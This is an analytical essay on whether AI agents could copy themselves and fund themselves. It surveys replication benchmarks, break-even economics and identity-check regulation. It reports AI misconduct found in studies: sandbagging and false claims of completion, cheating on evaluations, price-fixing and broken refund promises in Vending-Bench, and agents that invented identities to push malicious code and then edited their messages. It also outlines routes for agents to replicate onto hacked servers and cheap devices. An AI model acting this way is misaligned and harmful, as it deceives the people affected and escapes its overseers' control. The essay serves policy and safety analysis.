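Whether ten attempts are a fair allowance depends on the task. An agent that fills in a sign-up form wrongly can start again, but one that sets off an alarm while copying weights out of a company's servers probably cannot. The allowance matters even more when an agent has to complete several tasks in a row. If an agent has a 7 per cent chance of passing each of four stages on any one attempt, it gets through all four about one time in 14 with ten attempts at each stage, and about one time in 42,000 with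 a single attempt at each.

The models did best where a website or program offered clearly defined steps, as cloud companies' sites do, and worst where they had to build something that would keep working. The identity check was the only money-related task that every model failed completely, and the Institute thought this would keep agents out of ordinary finance unless people helped them. But it expected scores on the check to improve substantially, because image generation had improved since the tests.

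In these results, agents were better at getting machines than at running on them. The Fudan systems copied themselves, but the researchers had done much of the setup for them, while the agents in RepliBench had to build lasting deployments from scratch.

Agents' good results at obtaining resources have a similar weakness. A simulated cloud company rejects customers only for reasons its designers included, while real companies have staff and software that look for suspicious customers. The ranking of the four domains therefore partly reflects how hard the researchers made the tasks in each.

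### Scores since then

All of these models are now more than a year old, and scores have risen. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The report also cites outside data that put the gap between the best private and open models at four to eight months. If that gap held, open models would have reached the same level by about spring 2026.

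The order of difficulty did not change much in 2025. In third-quarter results, the top five models were still best at obtaining computing power and money and still struggled to replicate and keep their access, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Later experiments suggest that the replication stage has since become much easier, at least for the strongest models. In their May 2026 experiments, Air and colleagues found that the copies an AI agent installed on a machine it had broken into could sometimes break into another machine and copy themselves again. The researchers ran the same test on three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus. These figures leave out the runs in which the model refused:

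| Model | Released | Runs | Got control of the machine | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 29 |

The oldest of the three Claude models gained access every time but could rarely get a model running afterwards. Nine months later, Claude models could usually do both. They copied Qwen's weights, not their own. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes with GPT-5 to 12 in 36 runs with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

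*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested a different part of copying: whether a model could write a self-copying program from scratch. A program counted only if its copies could also make copies. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the 18 smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines succeeded. This suggests a threshold of around 30 billion weights for now, though many of the models had only one try.

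Copying is therefore no longer a rare ability among strong models that have a machine to use. This counts against the copying test as a measure of danger, since many models can pass it, and the remaining question is how an agent gets the machine.

### Machines that nobody pays for

RepliBench was designed to support the conclusion that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate. The Institute adds that this holds "under the model we are considering", which matters because a fault tree can contain alternative routes to the same result, and an agent that fails at one may take another. For example, an agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal any weights, and an agent on a stolen machine doesn't need an account, an identity or any money.

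An agent that broke into a machine with a suitable graphics processor would avoid rent that might otherwise take its whole income. Air and colleagues' smaller models run on one such processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. The agent in the earlier example earned $36 a day.

The May 2026 results therefore weaken the argument that money is the bottleneck, but they do not refute it, because suitable machines are hard to find. Air and colleagues told their agents which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a server that is reachable, is vulnerable and has enough graphics memory, and only a small share of servers on the internet have that much memory. The researchers think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to self-replication in the wild, but they did not test this.

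In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers looked at whether cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes, could replace expensive machines (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They also split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes, which worked, but slowly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The boxes would cost about $55 each, or $825 in total, and if they belonged to other people, the owners would be paying for the electricity.

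Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps of spreading but made mistakes when they had to combine them. The model that spread through Anthropic's eight-machine network was GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If small models keep improving at their past rate, the researchers expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They estimate that the number of infected devices would then double every few days, which is slow for a computer worm but faster than an agent could spread if it had to save up for each copy.

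In the same study, when small models left notes for the copies that came after them, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, according to Nolan. The models' weights did not change. A line of copies can thus adapt and become more reliable by recording what worked, so a test of a single fresh copy would underestimate what the line can do.

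Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the researchers had told the agents to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". That is a fair description of the spreading test, which ran on cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The experiment with real television boxes was separate, and the study did not show a model spreading across real household devices. The forecast for the end of the year is also an extrapolation. Still, Kurtzer's objection is mostly about how an agent would get into a device, and many cheap devices are badly secured. It does not cast much doubt on the finding that an ordinary television box can run part of a useful model.

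An agent running on hijacked televisions would meet a self-funding test only if the law counted stolen computing power as funding. Existing criminal law would cover the break-in only if someone intended it. A copying test would apply once the agent copied itself to a second device, but by then it would add little to the law against hacking.

### What simulated tasks leave out

Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. In RepliBench, models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that looked unethical. Scores that include such runs understate what the models could do if they tried. The AI Security Institute has since searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming and found none, but it cautions that its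 monitoring software could have missed them.

Cheating can have the opposite effect, making a model look more capable than it is. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the Institute put five leading models through 475 runs each of a set of hacking tests, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the software that marked them. Those were not replication tests, but replication tests also rely on software to decide whether a task is complete.

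The tests also leave out defenders. Air and colleagues' target machines each had one weakness and none of the layers of protection that companies normally add. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who compared such environments to "soft jelly" and thought that a company with even a medium level of monitoring would be much harder to attack. Air and colleagues list signs that a defender could look for, including very large file transfers and unusual use of graphics processors. But each copy in their experiment took only 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

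The best evidence from outside a simulation came by accident, from a hacking exercise that the AI Security Institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The Institute gave the agents live internet access and switched off some of the safety filters. Its *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, which Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* covers in more detail, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. When people confronted it, it edited its earlier messages and considered starting again under a new identity. Some agents also found and reused account details that an agent in an earlier run had left behind.

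So agents can get some kinds of account on the real internet, and they look for another way when someone objects. This is more than RepliBench could show in 2025. But a human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and the Institute's security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents were also running on the Institute's machines at its expense, and they were trying to solve the exercise they had been given. The incident is weak evidence about whether they could have kept going without a sponsor, or would have tried to. The Institute had reported in December 2025 that it had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

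There is less evidence for persistence than for the other abilities, although an adaptation test would depend on it. RepliBench measured it through separate component tasks. Air and colleagues' longest chain put copies on three machines on different continents, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers ended the experiment. The last copy was still working, but nobody had tried to remove it.

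## Whether AI agents can earn more than they cost

An agent that has installed itself on a rented machine still has to pay the rent. The earlier examples assumed an agent that earns 36 dollars a day and costs 30 dollars a day to run, but it is still unclear whether a real agent could do this with lawful work. Most of the evidence covers only revenue or only costs.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid computer work AI agents can do to a client's standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) for the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They gathered past projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring website Upwork and kept 240 of the projects, including logos, sound effects, data analysis and architectural drawings. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project cost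 the client $200 and took the freelancer 11.5 hours.

An agent receives the client's brief and files, then submits finished work. Three trained reviewers compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent at the launch had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. On 10 November a later version, Fable 5.2, led the ranking with 41.3 per cent, almost twice the next model's score, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article. The Center says that the best score doubles every three months, which fits the record so far but cannot continue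 much longer because the score cannot exceed 100 per cent.

An agent that passes 41 per cent of its projects can still lose money. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other models up to $50. If a client pays $200 for work that passes and nothing for work that fails, an agent with a pass rate of 15.8 per cent earns about $32 per attempt on average, and one with a rate of 41.3 per cent earns about $83. Both lose money if they spend the full $150. On a project worth $633, the mean price in the index, the better agent would earn about $261 on average and make a profit. Real spending is probably lower than $150, because the Center set its limits so that not too many projects would reach them. But the Center also supplied a graphics processor and a computer with more than 30 professional programs, which a self-funded agent would have to get for itself.

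An agent that could choose its jobs would do better than average. Agents score best on audio, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval, and they do no worse on projects that took people longer. But to choose well, an agent must know when its work is good enough, and agents are bad at judging this. The Center built an AI judge to grade the projects and tuned it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human reviewers had accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that should have been produced from its 3D model. The 3D model was crude and had no textures, so a client who opened it would presumably have asked for a refund.

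The index's projects also involve no contact with the client, so an agent never has to find work, agree a price or settle a dispute. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this kind of test to go along with real usefulness, but they warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do in their own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

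### What clients will pay

The index values each project at what a person charged for it, but a self-funded agent would have to sell its work in a market where clients can also use AI.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that after ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, while the hourly rate became a better one. This should help an agent, which has no degree and may have no job history, but it would have to win customers by charging less.

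The cheap jobs are also disappearing. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is well within that range. The report also cites a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects posted in 2025, in which writing jobs fell by 32 per cent and translation jobs by 20 per cent. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year, but the average income per contract fell by 13 per cent. In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7 per cent of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply.

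Not all freelance work is getting cheaper. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in projects related to AI. Agents would probably have a harder time winning those projects, though, because they do worst on work where many files have to fit together.

Agents are best at the jobs that clients are most likely to stop paying others to do. A client who wants a logo can use the model the agent runs on and pay only for inference. The agent can charge more than that only if it adds something, such as finding clients who would never have thought to ask an AI, or checking the result better than the client could.

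### Running a business

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It called the experiment Project Vend and ran it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The agent lost money. It sold some goods for less than it had paid for them, and customers talked it into discounts. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run such a business.

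The second phase, later that year, used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. This is evidence of progress, since customers were spending their own money. But most of them worked for Anthropic and came because the shop was in their office, and some enjoyed trying to trick it. A shop without such customers or helpers to fill the fridge would have to pay for advertising and labour.

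Andon Labs also has a simulated version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for example because the agent misread a delivery date and then got stuck in a pointless argument about it. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year with about $8,000 on average. Some of its methods would have been unlawful, or close to it, in a real business. It promised a customer a refund and never sent it, and it agreed on prices with competing machines. A simulation that counts only the final balance will therefore overstate what an agent could earn lawfully.

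Newer models can set up a business with very little help. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer Ethan Mollick describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch one that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells sales representatives which park and water projects are getting money. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues. This preparation is impressive, but it isn't evidence of sales. Even at $20,000 a year, the newsletter would bring in about $55 a day before costs.

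### Agents that die when their money runs out

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested earning and spending together in simulated worlds of six agents, which ran on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day and 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Agents could gain energy only by solving hacking puzzles. There were three puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

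In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. Their 18,349 calls and 791 combined days of survival cost about 3,840 units, so they earned about a quarter of what they cost. The average puzzle earned them about 15 units, which means they nearly always solved the easiest one. The agents lasted 11 days on average, out of a possible 25. An agent that earned nothing and made calls at the average rate would have lasted about eight days.

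Zhang and Shang invented the prices, so their finding that the agents earned a quarter of what they cost is not an estimate for the real economy. If they had set the puzzle prices four times higher, the same agents would have broken even. Their setup also had no customers and no competitors who could offer the solutions for less.

Any self-funding test has to specify whose income to count, and the experiment is more useful on that question. In the main worlds, agents gave each other energy 86 times, though nobody had told them to support each other. Of these gifts, 34 went to an agent with too little energy for its next daily charge, and 32 of those were enough to cover it. An agent that fails the break-even condition may therefore survive on what its neighbours earn, and a regulator who looked only at its own accounts would wrongly conclude that it was about to stop.

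### Why measures of cost disagree

Researchers who have measured the cost of running AI models agree that it is falling fast, but their estimates differ widely. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. A token is the unit of text companies charge for, usually a word or part of one. Epoch tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on a test. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues in MIT's FutureTech group, found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

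Epoch compared prices per token, whereas the FutureTech researchers compared the cost of running a whole test at a fixed level of performance. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so they may use many more tokens per question, and only the second measure includes the cost of the extra tokens.

An agent that sells its work needs a third figure, the cost of a completed task. If it can recognise its failures and try again, this is

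cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ success rate

Suppose an old model costs $1 per million tokens, uses a million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. A completed task costs $2 on average. A new model costs half as much per token but uses five million tokens per attempt. If it also succeeds half the time, a completed task costs $5 on average.

The cost of a task can also fall faster than the price of a token. OpenAI cut the token prices of its Astra model by 20 per cent in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). By OpenAI's own figures, the new version cost less than a third as much as the old one on a test of professional work, so it must have needed far fewer tokens. OpenAI also put the new version's cost at about 5 per cent of the cost of Fable 5.2 at Fable's most expensive setting.

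Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). However, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it used almost four times as many tokens as the median model on a standard set of tests and cost an average of $26.54 per task. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that many tasks already aren't worth its price. The model with by far the best score on the Remote Labor Index is also one of the most expensive to run. An agent using a cheaper model would keep more of each payment but would be paid for fewer tasks.

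### How soon an agent could break even

Suppose an agent earns $30 a day and uses 20 million tokens a day at an average of $3 per million, which costs $60. (The same tokens, nine-tenths of them input, would cost $224 on Fable 5.2 before discounts.) If costs fall by a factor of k each year and earnings stay the same, the agent breaks even after t years, when 60 ÷ k^t = 30, so t = ln 2 ÷ ln k.

At the top of the FutureTech range, with k = 10, the agent breaks even after about 3.6 months, and at the bottom, with k = 5, after about 5.2. The agent itself doesn't have to improve. But earnings may fall too:

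| Costs fall each year by | Earnings fall each year by | Agent breaks even after |
|---|---|---|
| a factor of 10 | nothing | 3.6 months |
| a factor of 5 | nothing | 5.2 months |
| a factor of 5 | 13 per cent | 5.7 months |
| a factor of 5 | half | 9.1 months |
| a factor of 5 | a factor of 5 | never |

The 13 per cent is the fall in average income from Upwork's AI contracts, and at that rate competition would hardly delay the agent. But people did most of that work, and they have rent to pay and won't work for almost nothing. If many agents offered the same service, each could cut its price whenever inference became cheaper, and earnings would fall with costs. Economists would expect this outcome, shown in the last row, in a market where anyone can start an identical agent. Whether a given agent breaks even therefore depends less on the price of tokens than on whether it can do something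 its competitors can't.

Costs other than inference also set a minimum for the total. If the agent pays another $6 a day for a server and that price stays the same, it needs 6.8 months instead of 5.2, and its total cost can never fall below $6 a day.

### A threshold that moves

These trends cause trouble for any law that sets a fixed number. Suppose a statute covered agents that spend more than $50 a day on inference, on the theory that only agents that spend a lot can do much harm. It would cover the agent in the example today, when a sponsor pays half its costs. A year later, with costs down by a factor of 5 and earnings unchanged, the agent would spend $12 a day, keep $18 and need no sponsor, but the statute would no longer cover it.

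A threshold in computing power has the same weakness, since better methods get more out of the same computing power. The $100 million limit in the AI Kill Switch Act would also go out of date unless the Secretary lowers it, because equally capable models will drop below the limit as cloud prices fall.

A threshold defined as a ratio, such as income divided by running costs, doesn't go out of date in this way, because break-even is always a ratio of one. But as costs fall, less capable agents will reach it. An agent that uses the same 20 million tokens a day but earns only $3 has a ratio of 0.05, far short of self-sufficiency. If costs fall by a factor of 5 each year and its earnings hold steady, it will reach a ratio of one in about 22 months without gaining any new abilities.

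That may be the right result if the law is meant to ensure that someone can always stop an agent by refusing to pay, because by then nobody could stop this one that way, but it is a poor result if the law is meant to find the agents that could do serious damage. It is also unfair to owners. A model provider could cut its prices, and the next day thousands of people who had changed nothing would own illegal agents. A criminal offence would need at least a grace period, or a rule that the owner must have known the agent had crossed the line. A duty that is easy to meet, such as keeping a way to take the agent's money back, could apply from the first day at any ratio of earnings to costs, and the exact position of the line would then matter much less.

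### What would settle the question

The missing evidence is a set of complete financial accounts from agents that sell lawful services to strangers. Researchers could give each of 30 agents $1,000, an open-weight model on a rented server and a way to receive payments, and leave them alone for six months. The agents would have to say that they are AI. The accounts would cover every cost, including failed attempts, refunds and any help from people, and would leave out gifts and token sales, which come more from curiosity or speculation than from work. A lawyer would also have to check whether each agent made its money legally, given what happened on Vending-Bench.

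If all 30 agents lost money, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one such agent in ten can support itself. If several made a profit, they should repeat the experiment with 300 agents selling in the same markets. If the profits then disappeared, only a few agents would be able to fund themselves lawfully, however cheap inference became. If the profits lasted, the earlier example of seven copies after 90 days would look much more plausible.

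## Whether identity checks can cut off money and computing power

An agent that earns more than it costs to run still needs companies to rent it a machine or sell it access to a model, and to hold its money. Some proposals would therefore regulate those companies. If every bank, exchange and cloud company had to know which person was behind each account, an agent with nobody behind it couldn't open one. The rule would apply however many copies the agent had and whatever it earned, so courts wouldn't have to define a copy or audit an agent's income.

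### Who has to check identity now

Banks have worked this way for decades under the name "know your customer". The duty covers much of the financial system but hardly any of the market for computing power. In simplified form, US law requires the following:

| Business | Duty | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Verify each customer's identity before opening an account, identify the people who own or control a company, and report suspicious payments | People who use a customer's account with the customer's permission |
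| Card networks | Guard against money laundering by the banks they admit | Cardholders, whom the bank that issues the card must check |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Register as money transmitters, run a programme against money laundering and keep records on customers | People who never use an exchange |
| Issuers of stablecoins (tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a dollar) | Under the GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, verify their customers and be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order | People who received the tokens from someone else |
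| Self-held wallets, where the owner keeps the secret key | None | Everyone |
| Companies that rent out computing power | No general duty | Everyone |

When owners hold their own wallets, no company controls the money, so there is no company the law can require to check the owner's identity. Stablecoins are a partial exception. The issuer can't close a wallet, but it can freeze its own tokens in any wallet, and agents seem to use stablecoins a good deal. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) mentions 13 million payments by AI agents on one cryptocurrency network, all settled in stablecoins. However, a freeze only helps once someone has identified the agent's wallet.

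Cloud companies rely on others to check who their customers are. When the US Department of Commerce asked them in 2021 what they collected from new customers, practices varied, but most companies asked for an email address and a means of payment. If the customer pays by card, a bank has at some point checked someone's identity, though not necessarily the customer's. But when the money comes from a self-held cryptocurrency wallet, the law may not require anyone to be identified at any stage.

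### The cloud-customer rule

The United States has been trying to fill this gap since 19 January 2021, when President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, out of concern about hacking. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers so that their attacks would come from American addresses, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks.

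The Commerce Department took three years to propose a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes a problem similar to that of an adaptive agent. It says hackers who lose one server "can quickly move to replacement infrastructure" from another American provider, and resellers abroad might keep no record of who these customers were.

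Under the proposal, a provider would collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a company customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. Each provider could choose its own methods, as long as they gave it a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would also have to decide in advance when a failed check would lead it to refuse an account, watch it more closely or close it. Foreign resellers would have to run similar programmes. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict accounts for particular people or countries with a record of misusing American servers.

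The rule would have applied to free trials as well as paid services, so foreign customers would have needed an identity check to get the promotional credits that could cover an agent's costs.

Three things would have limited the proposal's effect on self-funded agents. Providers would not have had to verify American customers, and the department asked the public whether the details collected would be enough to tell Americans from foreigners. The foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies were exempt, because commenters had argued that the president's order did not extend to them. The proposal also did not address customers that were neither people nor organisations. It required providers to identify the individuals behind an account. A lone agent has none, so a careful provider would presumably have turned it away, but only if the provider discovered that no one was behind the account.

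SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, argued that identity checks might not deter malicious customers and could lead to evasion, higher costs and less privacy, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. The think tank ITIF complained that almost a decade after declaring a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015, the government had published little about the exact threat or how the rule would reduce it (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024)).

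The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and the department does not seem to have issued a final rule since. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, has listed the proposal as "processing consultation" since that date, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not yet enacted. The proposal would also have made cloud companies report foreigners who trained large AI models on their machines, but Trump revoked the 2023 order behind that requirement in January 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-33* records that revocation but mentions none for the 2021 order on identity checks, which it also lists, so the government could probably still finish the identity-check part of the rule.

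### Regulating the sellers of chips

In November 2026 the same bureau instead regulated the companies that supply the processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop restricted customers from getting round export controls by renting chips in third countries. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies to data centres that later change their use of the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

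This is the best existing example of a chokepoint. Thousands of companies rent out computing power, but only a few design high-end processors, and Nvidia sells most of them. A government can supervise a handful of chip suppliers and leave them to question the data centres. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data centre withholds the information, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to know its customers.

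The rule wouldn't affect a self-funded agent, though, because the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. An Nvidia H100 processor counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. The largest model in the experiments by Air and colleagues ran on two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the same amount as an H100. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and a lone agent doesn't have a headquarters.

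Lowering the threshold to two processors would bring small rentals within the rule, but nearly every customer of every data centre would then need checking, and the advantage of dealing with a few large companies would be gone. The lower threshold also wouldn't affect chips people already own. Many useful models run on home computers, and Zhou and Freeman's television boxes don't contain any processor that the export rules cover.

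The government's authority to regulate rentals this way is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised companies that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. A company challenging the rule would cite that advice, along with the bureau's past support for a bill to give it this power, which it apparently backed because it thought it needed one.

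Enforcement also varies between countries. The November rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because the bureau saw a risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, lets some chips go to China and Macau if the recipient screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote access. American officials have limited means of checking how well a data centre in Macau does this.

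### Websites that want to know who an agent works for

Large companies have begun blocking AI agents for their own reasons. On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that shops, books travel and fills in forms for its user. Amazon blocked it within two weeks. In October JPMorgan Chase confirmed that it did not let outside agents operate its retail customers' accounts. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts, "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them". Outside tools can read some account data at JPMorgan but cannot send money or pay a bill. Centrum.cz's *Amazon, banky i aerolinky zavírají dveře AI agentům*, a Czech news article, reports that Bank of America requires human approval for outgoing payments, and that Citigroup reportedly does not let outside agents log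 in at all.

Amazon's main complaint was that Muse did not identify itself. Since March 2026, Amazon's rules have required agents to identify themselves as agents, not to pose as ordinary users, and to leave when told to. An agent has to include a short piece of text in each request it sends to the site, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. This text labels the sender as a program, but anyone can write it, and it doesn't prove who the program works for. Meta replied that Muse asks its user to approve every transaction, but Daodu explains that this happens inside Muse, where Amazon can't see it.

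Proof, a Boston company that sells identity checks, has published a protocol called x401 that lets a website require evidence linking an agent to a particular person before accepting a transaction. Proof's system will have checked that person against a government identity document and a biometric signature. If enough websites required this evidence, an agent with no person behind it would be unable to buy from them, while an honest company's agent would be delayed only slightly. The protocol is new, and Proof has an interest in its success.

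Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give agents a reason to identify themselves by letting approved agents use certain large online platforms. It would also create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents, according to a draft summary from Sen. Warner's office (2026). Independent bodies would vet the companies that provide agents, and each provider would have to link every agent to the identity of its human operator, CyberScoop reported. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar register that would also record each copy and the limits on its copying.

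These schemes would mostly affect agents that already have a sponsor. Muse acts for a known user, on accounts that the user opened, and Meta can switch it off. A self-funded agent that sells programming work does not need to shop on Amazon or log in to a stranger's bank account, though it might need somebody's bank account if its clients insisted on paying by transfer. It does need hosting firms, model providers and websites where it can find work, so it would be affected if they demanded proof of identity.

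Blocking every agent that identifies itself could make matters worse, because it rewards agents that don't. This is already a risk because, since 15 September, new websites that use the internet company Cloudflare have by default blocked agents acting for users on pages with advertisements, although owners can change the setting. Ordinary defences against bots also stop agents that a site wants to admit. Walmart's checks interrupted Meta's Muse, although Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, and the property site Zillow says its defences sometimes catch agents it permits (Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*).

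Companies that block outside agents also have commercial motives. Amazon has its own feature for buying from other brands' websites, and the banks that exclude outside agents are developing their own, so their decisions to block are poor evidence of how dangerous agents are. The law on blocking is also unsettled. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, and in August an appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Engadget says the dispute is unresolved, while SC Media reports that a court dismissed the case but left Amazon free to block agents that break its terms.

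### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations find agents on their own networks. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it in the House on 9 September 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to publish guidance within a year on how an organisation can:

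- keep a continuous inventory of every agent running on its systems;
- verify who built and who operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word;
- monitor agents as they work, including for data theft and for behaviour outside their approved limits;
- allow, deny or withdraw an agent's access at any time.

*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, says the inventory is needed because employees, software suppliers and contractors can all start agents without the organisation knowing. This makes the bill more useful against stolen computing power than against rented computing power. With a working inventory, staff at the firm with the neglected office server would see a program that nobody had approved and could shut it down without knowing whether it was a copy, whether it earned anything or who had released it.

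The bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), though federal agencies and their contractors would have to follow them. Gottheimer therefore exaggerated when he told the news agency IANS that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", because a driver's licence is mandatory. Nothing in the bill's main provisions would require a hosting firm to find out who rents its machines, so the law would affect an agent that pays its own hosting bill only if its host adopted the standards and applied them to customers.

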